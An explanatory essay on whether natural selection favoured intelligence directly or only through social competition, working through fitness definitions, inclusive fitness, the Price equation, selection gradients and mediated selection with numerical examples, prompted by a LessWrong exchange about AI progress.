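# Did Evolution Select for Intelligence Directly, or Only Through Social Competition?

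## The question and the ideas it needs

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help their bearers leave descendants become more common over the generations. In one line of apes it led to a brain capable of mathematics and metallurgy, and biologists have argued for decades about how. According to the social brain hypothesis, the demands of living with others drove the evolution of large primate brains. Rival accounts stress the difficulty of finding food or coping with a changeable climate. A more basic question is whether selection ever favoured intelligence for its own usefulness, or whether intelligence rose because it won social contests or came along with some other trait.

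This question came up in an early 2020 exchange on the web forum LessWrong. Sammy Martin (2020), in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, wrote that evolution had raised intelligence "only indirectly and intermittently by optimizing for winning at social competition". In the human line, on this account, evolution then "briefly switched to optimizing for increased intelligence", and intelligence grew very fast, though without a jump. A reader asked for references and objected, "I thought biological evolution always optimizes for inclusive genetic fitness." Martin replied that this is true by definition, but that the traits evolution promotes change as conditions do. Martin's source was an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, though the reader had expected one from biology.

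Christiano argued that human abilities arrived abruptly because evolution began to favour them only late. He expected AI to improve without sudden jumps because its developers pursue usefulness throughout. A different argument about AI is that a trained system may not pursue the objective its developers trained it on, just as people do not pursue the fitness that selection favoured. Nate Soares (2022) defends the claim about people in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*.

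### Selection and fitness

Selection needs variation that parents pass on. If some birds have longer bills than others, if chicks tend to resemble their parents in bill length, and if long-billed birds raise more chicks, then the population's average bill length increases. This process has no foresight or goal, so saying that selection "optimises" a trait is a figure of speech.

Fitness puts a number on "raises more chicks". Absolute fitness, as Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, define it, is the expected number of surviving offspring that an individual produces over one complete life cycle. The word "expected" matters, because a bird that lightning kills in its first summer was unlucky and not necessarily unfit. Relative fitness is the same quantity divided by the population average, and it determines which types spread. In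 the simple case of asexual reproduction:

new share of a type = old share × (fitness of the type ÷ average fitness)

Suppose one animal in a hundred carries a variant and leaves three young on average, while the others leave two. The average across the population is then 2.01, and the variant's share in the next generation is 1% × 3 ÷ 2.01, or about 1.5%. If this continued, most of the population would carry the variant within a few dozen generations.

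Luck matters a great deal while a variant is still rare. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated a new mutation's chance of escaping early extinction in a population of constant size, where carriers leave 1 + *s* surviving offspring on average and everyone else leaves one. If *s* is small, that chance is about 2*s*. A mutation that gives its carriers 5% more surviving offspring, whether through a slightly better brain or any other trait, would therefore disappear about nine times in ten.

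Whether evolution optimises fitness by definition, as Martin held, depends on what fitness means. Biologists use the word both for a short-term count of offspring, which they assign to each type in a model, and for the long-term fate they derive from it. Smith and colleagues show that the two can rank types differently, using the example of an annual plant whose seeds may either sprout or lie dormant. In an illustration with invented numbers, each sprouting seed leaves four new seeds in a wet year and none in a drought, wet and dry years are equally likely, and dormant seeds always survive. A type whose seeds all sprout multiplies by two in the average year, but the first drought wipes it out. A type that keeps half its seeds dormant multiplies by 2.5 in wet years and by 0.5 in dry ones. Its average is only 1.5, but it grows by a quarter over a wet year and a dry year together, so it persists.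 "Selection favours fitness" is therefore a tautology only if fitness means whatever predicts which types spread, and it can be false if fitness means the expected number of offspring in a single season.

### Relatives and inclusive fitness

The reader's objection concerned *inclusive* fitness, which includes a second way for an animal to pass on its genes. An animal shares genes with its relatives, so helping them reproduce also spreads copies of its own. Haldane is supposed to have joked, as Birch and Okasha (2015) recall, "I would lay down my life for two brothers or eight cousins." Full brothers share half their genes by recent descent and first cousins an eighth, so saving either group would, on average, preserve as many copies of his genes as his death would lose.

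The biologist W. D. Hamilton developed this idea into a theory in 1964. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours a trait if *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness between the acting animal and the recipient, *b* is the reproductive success the recipient gains, and *c* is the reproductive success the acting animal loses.

*Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* applies the rule to field data from a small bird in which some adults help to raise another pair's brood. It measures the effects of helping in male recruits, which are young males that survive to join the breeding population. An average brood has 8.9 chicks, 53% of them male, and a helper raises the recruitment rate by 0.062. Multiplying these gives about 0.29 extra male recruits. The helper's relatedness to the brood is 0.16, so the extra recruits carry the equivalent of 0.047 of the helper's genome. The brood's father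 also survives slightly better, which adds roughly 0.001 to that.

Helping lowers the helper's own chance of survival by 0.23. A surviving male has a 0.26 chance of producing a male recruit the following year, and his relatedness to that recruit is 0.48, so the cost of helping is 0.23 × 0.26 × 0.48, or 0.0287. The benefit is larger, at about 0.048, so selection can favour helping even though it is strictly altruistic, meaning that it reduces the bird's own expected reproduction.

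Hamilton's rule is a condition on a trait, whereas inclusive fitness, as Hamilton meant it, is a property of an individual. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, quotes Hamilton's original method for calculating it, which starts with the offspring an animal raises and removes the effects of neighbours' help or harm. It then adds the animal's effects on its neighbours' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. If a tit raises extra chicks because it received help, those chicks therefore count towards the helper's inclusive fitness, weighted by relatedness, and not towards the tit's own.

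Iritani and West, in *Using inclusive fitness and eco-evolutionary theory to model cultural evolution*, call inclusive fitness the most general answer to the question of what organisms are selected to maximise, partly because it depends only on the organism's own traits, so an individual could in principle maximise it. Birch is more guarded about the claim that evolution always optimises inclusive fitness. Birch calls the most general version of Hamilton's rule "tautology-like" because it redescribes an evolutionary change in finer detail, much as a state-by-state tally redescribes the result of an American presidential election, and predicts nothing by itself. Treating inclusive fitness as a property of an individual also requires assuming that reproductive success is a sum of separate contributions, each attributable to one actor. Real social life often violates this, for instance when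 two helpers together achieve more than twice what one can. Birch concludes that the assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly in real populations, but hold approximately under the kind of weak selection that Hamilton thought responsible for complex adaptations.

That is good enough for brains if brains grew by many small steps. The reader's principle was correct and slightly less trivial than Martin suggested in reply. But it also applies to bills and seed germination, so it cannot settle whether selection ever favoured intelligence in particular.

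### Three readings of "optimised for"

Martin and the reader were using one verb for two claims, and a third often slips in beside them.

"Evolution optimised for X" may mean that X is the *measure of success*, the quantity that determines which types spread. X is then always some kind of fitness, and evidence about a particular species has little bearing on that claim.

It may instead mean that X is the *favoured trait*. That is, in a certain population at a certain time, individuals with more X left more descendants because of what X did for them. Biologists call such a trait the target of selection. The target can change from thick fur in one millennium to thin fur in another while the measure of success stays the same. Iritani and West use "target" for inclusive fitness itself, which shows how easy it is to confuse the two readings. Whether intelligence was ever a target is an empirical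 question, and the answer may differ between apes, crows and humans, and between periods.

Or the claim may be that X is *what the evolved creature itself wants*, which is a claim about psychology. A long-tailed tit that feeds chicks at a relative's nest spreads its genes, but it needs no concept of a gene to do so, since an urge to feed chicks in the right circumstances would be enough.

None of these claims implies another. Biologists sometimes talk of an organism as if it were an agent pursuing fitness, and sometimes of selection as if it were an agent choosing among traits. According to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Samir Okasha argues that one of these descriptions can also fit when the other does not, because the models in which selection reliably produces well-adapted organisms make restrictive assumptions that do not always hold.

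These distinctions resolve much of the disagreement in the 2020 exchange. The reader was right about the measure of success, while Martin's claim was about the favoured trait. That claim has three parts, each of which could be true or false separately: success in social competition was the target of selection for most of primate history, intelligence rose only as a means to that success, and this changed in the human line. Christiano's argument needs something like the third part. The argument from human goals to AI goals depends on the gap between the measure of success and what the creature wants.

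### What counts as intelligence, and how biologists measure it

A workable definition of intelligence is reasoning ability and behavioural flexibility, which is how *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus* defines "cognitive abilities". Researchers can test few living species for either, and no extinct ones, so they rely on indirect measures. Much of the disagreement about the evolution of intelligence is about these measures.

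Brain size is the most common stand-in for intelligence. Healy, in *Adding the neuro to cognition*, attributes its popularity to the hope of studying species that nobody keeps in captivity, and researchers have since applied it to dinosaurs and extinct whales. *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* cites some support for the measure. In a comparison of 39 carnivore species, brain size relative to body size predicted success at opening a puzzle box, and in a comparison of primates, absolute brain volume correlated with the ability to hold back an impulse. The paper also calls the general hypothesis linking brain size to cognition "highly controversial".

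One problem with using brain size to measure intelligence is that brains do many things besides reasoning. Healy points to regions such as the hypothalamus and the motor cortex, which add to a brain's size without doing what most researchers would call cognition. Mammal brains range from 0.04 grams in the Etruscan shrew to 10 kilograms in the sperm whale, and nobody thinks that mammals' abilities differ by anything like that factor. Researchers usually correct for body size, since a large body needs more brain to run it, but the correction can rank species wrongly. According to *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*, capuchin monkeys have larger brains for their body size than gorillas do, even though gorillas show greater measured ability. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* describes the evidence linking brain size to ability within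 a species as equivocal, with a positive result in guppies and none in laboratory mice.

Measurements of brain size are less reliable than the graphs in this literature suggest. Hooper, Brett and Thornton (2022), in *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses*, gathered published figures for 1,473 bird species. For the maroon-bellied parakeet, the range between the smallest and largest estimates included the brain sizes of 159 other species. They then ran comparative analyses on 59 species of crows and their relatives, varying only choices that researchers could reasonably make either way. With one measure of climate, birds that stay in one place had larger brains than nomadic ones, and climate made no difference. With another measure, available for 46 of the species, climate mattered and movement did not. The estimated effects and their margins of error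 changed less than the conclusions did, so part of the instability comes from small samples with results close to the threshold of statistical significance, but many published studies have samples of about that size.

Problem-solving tests measure behaviour instead. The experimenter puts food in an unfamiliar box and records whether the animal gets it out. In *A problem with problem solving*, van Horik and Madden (2016) gave captive-reared pheasant chicks up to three such puzzles, each with a mealworm inside, testing 200 chicks on the first two puzzles and 100 on the third. If solving a puzzle reflected learning, solvers should have got faster with practice, but they did not. On the first puzzle they averaged 36 seconds the first time and 42 the second, a difference well within chance. Solvers did approach sooner and peck more than the other chicks. In one test, chicks were more likely to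 take the lid off an empty dish (12 of 17) than off one that held a worm (38 of 83). Seeing the worm seems to have led them to peck at the clear lid rather than at the matchstick and wire loop that would have lifted it.

A low success rate in such a test may therefore be weak evidence about the animals' intelligence. Van Horik and Madden cite other studies in which 15% of 62 hyenas and 10% of 135 meerkats succeeded. Some of the animals that failed may have been wary of the box or not hungry.

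Learning speed, measured by the number of trials an animal needs to learn a rule such as "the food is under the blue lid", seems closer to the definition. Motivation can still distort it, since a keen animal gets more practice. It also correlates inconsistently with the other tests. Some studies have found that good problem-solvers are quick learners, but among Galápagos woodpecker finches and tree finches, success on a foraging puzzle did not match success at learning to tell colours apart.

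How species rank also depends on the kind of task. *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* reviews a long series of laboratory tests on members of the crow family. Clark's nutcrackers, which live off stored food, typically beat their relatives at spatial tasks, while the highly social pinyon jays do better at tasks that mimic social problems. Results like these add to the doubt raised in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* about whether animals differ along a single scale of general intelligence that brain volume or neuron count could capture. If they do not, selection may have directly favoured a nutcracker's memory for its stores while doing little for the rest of its mind, and the question of whether selection favoured intelligence would need a separate answer for each ability.

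## Selection theory: what "directly" and "indirectly" can mean

Suppose average ability rises over many generations in a troop of monkeys, and the cleverer animals leave more young throughout. Martin's phrase "only indirectly" could describe either of two histories. In one, clever monkeys outmanoeuvre their rivals, reach a higher rank and breed more because of it. This is mediated selection, in which a trait improves some performance and the performance raises fitness. In the other, ability itself has no effect on how many young a monkey leaves, but some of the genes that raise it also protect against parasites, and resistant monkeys leave more young. Ability then rises as a correlated response, a change caused only by a genetic link to another trait under selection.

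A biologist who says that intelligence evolved "indirectly" may mean either mediated selection or a correlated response. In mediated selection, selection favoured intelligence, and the biologist is explaining what it was good for. If intelligence was a correlated response, selection did not favour it, and its usefulness played no part in its rise.

### Selection of a trait and selection for it

The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the difference with a child's toy in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), in a passage that the blog Hodges' Model (2017) reproduces. The toy is a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs, with holes that get smaller from the top disc to the bottom one. When a child drops in balls of several sizes and shakes the cylinder, the smallest balls end up at the bottom. The balls also differ in colour, as *From Toys to Games*, a philosophy paper on the example, notes.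 In Sober's version the smallest balls are all green, so the balls that reach the bottom are green.

In Sober's terms, there is selection *of* green balls here but selection *for* small size, because a ball's size determines whether it falls through. Changing one property at a time shows which one matters. A small green ball would still reach the bottom if it were painted red, but it would get stuck near the top if it were twice as wide.

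In the parasite story, ability is like the colour green. The rank story is harder to classify, because there ability affects breeding only through something else. Looking at how biologists measure selection helps settle the question.

### The Price equation

The Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s, divides any change in a population's average into a part that comes from selection and a part that comes from everything else. In words:

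change in the average of a trait = covariance between relative fitness and the trait + average difference between offspring and parent, weighted by the parent's relative fitness

In symbols:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

Here *z* is an individual's value for the trait, *w* is its relative fitness, and Δ*z* is the average difference between its offspring's trait values and its own. E is the average over the population. Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together, so it is positive if individuals with high trait values tend to leave more offspring than average.

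Four hypothetical animals that reproduce asexually score 8, 10, 10 and 12 on a test of ability and leave one, two, two and three young. The average score is 10 and the relative fitnesses are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5, so the covariance between score and relative fitness is 0.5. If the young exactly matched their parents, the next generation would average 10.5. If the young of the lowest and highest scorers instead fell halfway back towards the average, at 9 and 11, the second term would be −0.25 and the next generation would average 10.25.

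Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, derives the Price equation from simple algebra. An average is the sum of each value multiplied by its frequency, so it can change because the frequencies or the values change. A type's frequency changes by its old frequency times (*w* − 1), and the effects of these changes on the average add up to the covariance. The derivation assumes nothing about causes, so the equation is true of any population but cannot by itself distinguish selection for a trait from selection of it. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, argue that the equation's terms have a causal meaning only when someone adds substantive assumptions about what affects what.

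A trait can covary with reproductive success even when it is under neither direct nor indirect selection. Birds that lay early in the season typically raise more chicks, and laying date is heritable, so biologists expected birds to evolve earlier laying, but often they did not. According to Edelaar, Otsuka and Luque (2022), in *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution*, in many cases this is because females in good surroundings are in better condition, so they both lay earlier and raise more chicks. Their chicks do not inherit the good surroundings through their genes, so laying dates do not shift. Similarly, a study that found more offspring among clever monkeys would not by itself show selection for intelligence, since a well-fed infant might grow up both cleverer and more fertile.

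### Gradients and genetic links

Biologists who want to separate the possible causes usually turn to an equation that Russell Lande published in 1979:

Δz̄ = **G**β

The left-hand side is now a list of changes, one for each trait. β is the list of selection gradients. A trait's selection gradient is the change in relative fitness that goes with a small change in that trait while the other measured traits stay fixed. **G** is a table of genetic variances and covariances. A trait's genetic variance is the part of its variation that offspring reliably inherit from their parents. The genetic covariance of two traits measures how strongly they tend to be inherited together, either because the same genes affect both or because particular variants of different genes tend to occur in the same individuals.

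With only two traits, the equation for the first, which LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* writes out in full, is:

response of trait 1 = (genetic variance of trait 1 × gradient of trait 1) + (genetic covariance of traits 1 and 2 × gradient of trait 2)

A trait can evolve through direct selection, which is selection on the trait itself, measured by its own selection gradient. It can also evolve through a correlated response, when it is genetically correlated with another trait that selection favours. This can happen even if its own gradient is zero.

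Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, showed how to estimate the gradients in a living population. The older measure, the selection differential, is the difference between a trait's average before and after selection. Arnold (1983), in *Morphology, Performance and Fitness*, explains its weakness with the example of sparrows in an ice storm. If the survivors are larger on average than the birds were before the storm, large size may have helped them survive, or it may only have been correlated with a physiological advantage that did. The remedy is to measure several traits at once and fit a multiple regression of relative fitness on all of them. The regression in effect compares birds that are alike in every other measured trait, and the coefficient for size is the gradient for size.

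In this example, ability and parasite resistance are measured in standard deviations, which express how far an animal is from the average relative to the usual spread. Suppose that resistance has a gradient of 0.20, that ability has no effect on fitness, and that the two traits have a correlation of 0.3. Average ability then rises by 0.3 × 0.20, or 0.06, within a generation, because resistant animals survive and breed more successfully. A regression on ability alone would give ability a gradient of 0.06, while a regression on both traits would correctly give zero for ability and 0.20 for resistance.

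According to Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, the Lande and Arnold paper set off "a cottage industry of field studies". A competing approach, the Robertson–Price identity, predicts a trait's response from a single number, its genetic covariance with relative fitness. That number includes the influence of unmeasured traits, whereas Lande's equation covers only the measured ones. But Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) point out that the identity cannot distinguish selection on the trait itself from selection on its correlates. *A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution*, a study of wild red deer, makes the same criticism, noting that a trait may covary genetically with fitness without being selected at all. The identity may therefore be the safer tool for predicting whether monkeys will become more intelligent, but it is little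 help in explaining why.

### From trait to performance to fitness

Arnold's paper adds a way to study mediated selection. It divides a gradient into two parts, the effect of the trait on some performance and the effect of that performance on fitness:

selection gradient = (effect of trait on performance) × (effect of performance on relative fitness)

Arnold calls the two factors the performance gradient and the fitness gradient, and illustrates them with snakes, which swallow their prey whole. Several bones form a ring around the prey as it goes down, and a researcher might want to know whether selection acts on the length of one of them. The researcher would first feed each snake progressively larger prey in the laboratory to find its "breaking point", the prey circumference at which the snake is as likely to reject the prey as to swallow it. Regressing the breaking point on the bone lengths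 gives the performance gradients. To estimate the fitness gradient, the researcher would then mark the snakes, release them and later recapture them to learn whether good swallowers survive and reproduce better.

The division is practical because lifetime reproductive success is hard to measure in the wild, while performance is often easy to measure in a laboratory. It can also correct guesses based on anatomy. A snake's supratemporal, a bone at the back of the skull, is shorter than its lower jaw but might contribute more to swallowing if small differences in its length have a large enough effect. Arnold knew of no study that had measured both links when the paper appeared, though he and Albert Bennett had begun one by measuring 15 litters of newborn garter snakes and releasing them.

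If a trait affects fitness through more than one performance, the researcher multiplies the effects along each path and adds the products. This rule comes from path analysis, which the geneticist Sewall Wright devised in the 1920s, and it is exact when every relationship is linear. The relationship between rank and fitness may not be linear, since in some species the top male gets most of the matings and the difference between fifth and sixth place hardly matters. *Quantifying the causal pathways contributing to natural selection* (2020) extends Wright's rules to nonlinear relationships, in which the effect of a trait depends on where the animal already is on the curve.

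### A worked example

In a linear version of the monkey example, a monkey one standard deviation above average in ability ranks, on average, 0.4 standard deviations higher because of it. Each standard deviation of rank raises relative fitness by 0.25, or a quarter of the average number of offspring. Ability has no other effect on fitness, so its selection gradient is 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.10. If half the variation in ability is genetic in the relevant sense, so that its genetic variance is 0.5, average ability rises by 0.5 × 0.10, or 0.05 standard deviations per generation. If that rate stayed constant, average ability would rise by one standard deviation in 20 generations.

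Average ability can rise even in a troop where ability has no effect on fitness. Suppose ability has a genetic covariance of 0.15 with parasite resistance, which has a selection gradient of 0.20. Average ability then rises by 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 standard deviations per generation, or one standard deviation in about 33 generations. In one computer simulation of human evolution, brain size grows as a by-product in much the same way.

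Someone with only a series of skulls or test scores from each troop would see a steady rise in both troops and could not tell them apart. The difference appears when something interrupts the process. The table gives the response of ability per generation after each of several interventions.

| Intervention | Ability works through rank | Ability shares genes with parasite resistance |
|---|---|---|
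| None | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Assign ranks by lottery | 0 | 0.03 |
| Let every rank breed equally | 0 | 0.03 |
| Remove the parasites | 0.05 | 0 |
| Break the genetic link | 0.05 | 0 |

The genetic link would be easier to break if the two traits depend on different genes that happen to occur together, because the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction tends to separate such genes over time. If a single gene affects both traits, reshuffling cannot separate its effects, and selection for resistance will keep changing ability too.

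Another experiment, which comes closer to repainting the balls, would be to train some young monkeys so that they grow up one standard deviation more able than they otherwise would, without altering their genes. The training should raise their relative fitness by 0.10 on average if ability works through rank, but should make no difference if ability merely shares genes with resistance.

Both processes might operate together in a real troop. With the same numbers, and if resistance had no effect on rank, ability would rise by 0.08 per generation, and the mediated selection would account for 0.05 of that. Intelligence can therefore have evolved partly because selection favoured it and partly as a by-product, in proportions that may differ between species.

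### How a gradient can vanish

Suppose a second biologist studies the troop in which ability works through rank. The first biologist regressed relative fitness on ability alone and found a gradient of 0.10. The second also includes each monkey's rank in the regression and finds a gradient of 0.25 for rank and zero for ability. The troop hasn't changed, but the second regression compares monkeys of equal rank. Among those, the clever ones leave no more young than the others, because cleverness helps them reproduce only by raising their rank.

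Edelaar and colleagues discuss a version of this problem with leg length and running speed. If long legs help an animal escape predators only by making it faster, a regression that includes speed will show no selection on leg length.

Both biologists predict the same evolutionary change in ability. The second needs the genetic covariance between ability and rank, which is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.20, if ability is the only source of it. The predicted response of ability is its own genetic variance times zero, plus 0.20 × 0.25, which is again 0.05. But the whole response now comes from the second half of Lande's equation instead of the first, so mediated selection looks exactly like a correlated response. A reader who saw only the second biologist's results might conclude that ability was a by-product of selection for rank. The training experiment would show that this is wrong, since raising a monkey's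 ability would still raise its rank and the number of its young.

Morrissey (2014), in *Selection and evolution of causally-covarying traits*, stresses that neither biologist has made a statistical mistake. Here ability affects the extra variable, which in turn affects fitness, whereas the error in the laying-date case came from leaving out a common cause. Whether to include the extra variable depends on what the researcher wants to know. Economists face a similar choice when they divide a wage gap between two groups into the part that education accounts for and the part that might reflect discrimination. Frank notes that they have spent decades on how far such results depend on which predictors they include.

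Morrissey proposes also reporting the "extended" selection gradient, which is the total effect of a trait on relative fitness along every path. For ability in the monkey troop it is 0.10 whether or not anyone records rank. An analysis of 1,284 female Soay lambs on the Scottish islands of St Kilda, born between 1985 and 2009, shows what this measure can add. The measure of fitness was whether the lambs survived their first winter. Weight in August had a substantial direct effect on survival. Birth weight had very little direct effect, so an ordinary gradient would have made it seem unimportant, but its total effect was positive because lambs that were heavier at birth were also heavier in August. Being a twin also had little or no direct effect, but it lowered a lamb's chance of survival by reducing its weight at birth and in August.

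The two kinds of gradient can even have opposite signs. In Morrissey's analysis of wild oats grown in a greenhouse, plants with more total mass produced more seed because they had more and heavier seed-bearing stems. Once the regression included those stems, the gradient for total mass was negative, presumably because the rest of the plant takes resources to maintain. The same may well be true of brain size, since brain tissue uses a great deal of energy. If a biologist could measure everything a bigger brain helps an animal to do and include it all in the regression, the gradient for brain size would reflect only the energy the brain uses. It would then be negative even in a species where selection strongly favoured bigger brains.

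To estimate the extended gradient, the researcher must already know, or assume, what causes what. If high rank brings better food, and better food produces a cleverer adult, then rank is partly a cause of ability and 0.4 is too high an estimate. The data may not reveal this. Morrissey quotes Wright's 1934 warning that the observed correlations can show whether a causal scheme is possible, but not whether it is correct. To establish that, the researcher needs evidence from outside the data, such as the order in which events happen or, better still, an experiment.

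### Does winning by wits count?

By Sober's test, an ability that helps only through social competition is still selected for. If a monkey leaves more young because it outwits its rivals, there is selection for outwitting rivals and for whatever ability makes that possible. Similarly, suppose some of the balls in Sober's toy are soft rubber and can squeeze through holes slightly narrower than themselves. Softness helps a ball fall only by letting it become narrower, but softening a ball would still send it lower, so the toy selects for softness. It still does not select for colour, because repainting a ball would not change how far it falls.

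The mathematics of causal graphs, diagrams in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect, supports this reading. Lehtonen and Otsuka (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory of continuous traits from a causal perspective*, use the causal derivative, which multiplies the effects along each path from a trait to fitness and adds up the products. They describe it as measuring only selection for the trait. It is zero if the trait and fitness only share a cause, but effects that pass through several steps still count. For the monkeys it is 0.10. Morrissey likewise holds that the extended gradient is the measure closest to Sober's "selection for".

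It is still reasonable to keep the word "direct" for the last link in the causal chain. Lehtonen and Otsuka call one variable a direct cause of another only if a single arrow joins them, so on their usage rank is a direct cause of fitness in the monkey troop and ability a remote one. The distinction matters in practice because selection for ability in this troop requires both that ability decides rank and that rank decides breeding, and it stops if either condition fails. It also favours only the kinds of ability that help to win rank. A talent for remembering rivals' alliances would spread, while a talent for remembering where food is hidden might not. Martin's phrase about social competition is a fair description of such a population, and it conveys the dependence on rank that "selection favoured intelligence" leaves out.

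But this usage is hard to reconcile with Martin's account, because intelligence always affects fitness through something else. A nutcracker's memory for its stores raises its fitness only through the food it recovers, and a toolmaker's skill only through what the tools can do. The same is true of legs and eyes. If "directly" means "by a single arrow", selection has never directly favoured intelligence in any species, so it cannot have "switched" to doing so in the human line. It can have switched only in the sense that the total effect of intelligence on fitness grew, or that intelligence began to affect fitness through new paths as well as the social one.

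In these terms, evidence could decide Martin's claim. Suppose ability also helped the monkeys find food, with an effect of 0.3 on foraging success, and foraging success had an effect of 0.20 on fitness. That path would add 0.06 to the 0.10 that comes through rank, so social competition would account for five-eighths of the total. The claim that intelligence rose *only* by winning social contests means that the effect through every other path was close to zero for most of primate history.

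## Selection theory: why the favoured traits change

In the example of the monkey troop, an increase of one standard deviation in rank always raised relative fitness by a quarter. In reality, a trait's effect on fitness varies with the weather, the food supply and the other animals, and sometimes it changes because the population itself has evolved. A trait that once helped its bearers can start to reduce their fitness, even though it works as it did before.

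In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala objects to the common claim that evolution optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness, a premise in some arguments about the goals of AI. Sotala argues that selection favours particular traits, that which traits it favours keeps changing, and that fitness measures how strongly it favours them.

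### Breeding moths

Sotala imagines a breeder who owns 100 peppered moths and wants lighter ones. Colour depends on a single gene with a light and a dark version, and each moth carries two copies. The light version makes up 60% of all copies: 36 moths have two light copies, 48 have one of each, and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder lets all 36 moths with two light copies breed, along with 36 of the mixed moths and 8 of those with two dark copies, since some of these look light enough too.

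Suppose each of these moths passes on 100 copies of the gene. The next generation then receives 3,600 + 1,800 = 5,400 light copies and 1,800 + 800 = 2,600 dark ones. The light version's share has risen from 0.60 to 5,400 ÷ 8,000 = 0.675.

The original 120 light copies left 5,400 descendants, so the light version's fitness is 45. The 80 dark copies left 2,600, so the dark version's fitness is 32.5. The average fitness is 40, and the usual formula gives the light version a new frequency of 0.60 × 45 ÷ 40 = 0.675, which matches the count.

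Sotala finds it odd to say that the breeder was optimising the moths' fitness. The breeder wanted light moths, and the fitnesses of 45 and 32.5 measure how strongly the breeder's choices favoured lightness. A breeder who preferred dark moths would have given the dark version the higher fitness. The arithmetic would be the same if birds made the selection by eating the moths they noticed. Sotala therefore thinks it more informative to say that natural selection favoured a colour that suited the surroundings than that it favoured fitness.

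### How a favoured trait loses its advantage

Wild peppered moths in England went through such a change twice, both times from a cause outside the species. Most were light until the Industrial Revolution, when soot blackened the surroundings of some cities and made dark moths harder for birds to see. Dark moths became common there, and light moths took over again after the pollution fell.

In other cases, a trait loses its advantage as it spreads. Sotala borrows a textbook example of bacteria that make both a toxin and its antidote, each of which takes energy to produce. While these bacteria are rare, the toxin is worth the energy because it kills their competitors. Once they have taken over, every survivor has the antidote, so bacteria that stop making the toxin save energy and spread. When hardly any toxin remains, making the antidote wastes energy too, and bacteria that make neither do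 best. The population is then defenceless, and a strain that makes both can invade again. This is frequency-dependent selection, in which a trait's benefit depends on what traits others in the population have.

The bacteria also show how one trait can make another useful, since the antidote has no use until something makes the toxin. Similarly, the ability to learn by watching is more useful to an ape whose companions already do something worth copying. Smith and colleagues include such effects in their account of fitness, because organisms alter the surroundings that determine their own survival and reproduction. According to a passage quoted in *Host–parasite coevolution*, the geneticist R. A. Fisher thought that evolutionary change in other organisms probably mattered more than changes in climate.

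Selection cannot anticipate any of these changes. In *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, the biologist Alan Grafen (2018) says Darwin's central point is that selection is automatic and works without foresight. If a larger brain would help only an animal with a richer diet, selection will not enlarge the brain before the diet improves. Sexual reproduction adds a complication, which Birch explains in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*. A gene spreads if its current bearers do better than average, even if it will be harmful in the new gene combinations that their offspring inherit.

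The geneticist Sewall Wright pictured a population as climbing a landscape in which height stands for average fitness. Selection pushes the population up the nearest hill. It may stay there even if a much higher hill stands across a valley, because the first steps towards that hill lead down. *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011) describes Wright's proposal that chance changes can carry a small population across the valley, after which selection takes it up the higher hill. A species might therefore lack much intelligence either because more would never have raised its fitness or because the intermediate stages would have lowered it.

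Selection also does not favour a trait merely because the group would benefit. The usual illustration is a game in which animals contest a resource. "Hawks" fight for it, while "Doves" avoid fighting. In the version that Grafen simulates, each animal has a baseline of 5 offspring, the resource adds 2.5, and losing a fight subtracts 5. If everyone is a Dove, contestants share the resource on average and have 6.25 offspring each. A lone Hawk among them takes the whole resource every time and has 7.5, so Hawks spread. They stop spreading when they make up half the population, because they then meet each other so often that Hawks and Doves both average 5.625. The animals would average more offspring if all were Doves, but selection would still favour any Hawk that appeared among them.

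The outcome can differ among relatives. Hamilton's rule implies that restraint can spread if enough of its benefit goes to animals that carry the same genes.

### A model of social competition

A simple model applies this reasoning to intelligence. The animals live in a large group of non-relatives, and an individual's fitness is

fitness = 1 + 0.2(*z* − *m*) − 0.05*z*²

Here *z* is the individual's ability and *m* is the group's average ability, both measured from a starting level of zero. The middle term is the reward for being ahead of others in social contests. The last term is the burden of brain tissue, which rises faster and faster as ability increases.

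A small increase in an individual's own ability changes its fitness by 0.2 − 0.1*z* per unit. At the starting level the change is +0.2, so the cleverer animals leave more young and average ability rises. The gain shrinks as ability grows and reaches zero at *z* = 2.

In a group where everyone has the same ability, nobody is ahead, so the middle term disappears and fitness is 1 − 0.05*m*². Average fitness therefore falls from 1 to 0.8 as ability rises.

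| Ability of everyone in the group | Gain from slightly more ability, per unit | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.20 | 1.00 |
| 1 | +0.10 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 3 | −0.10 | 0.55 |

An animal in the final population would not benefit from being less clever. If its ability were 1 while the others stayed at 2, it would lose more in contests than it saved on brain tissue, and its fitness would be 0.75 instead of 0.8. They would all do better if they were all less clever, but selection depends on how each individual does relative to others in the group.

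Fitness here is relative to the starting population's and does not account for crowding, so a population with a fitness of 0.8 need not die out. If fewer young survive, each survivor may have more to eat, and the population can settle at a smaller size.

The model also explains how competition can increase a trait without improving anyone's position. A troop has the same number of high ranks however clever its members are. *Social competition as a driver of phenotype–environment correlations* illustrates this with good territories that allow their owners to breed early. Genes for competitive ability help an individual win such a territory, but the outcome also depends on its rivals' genes. When everyone inherits more competitive ability, the population does not breed correspondingly earlier.

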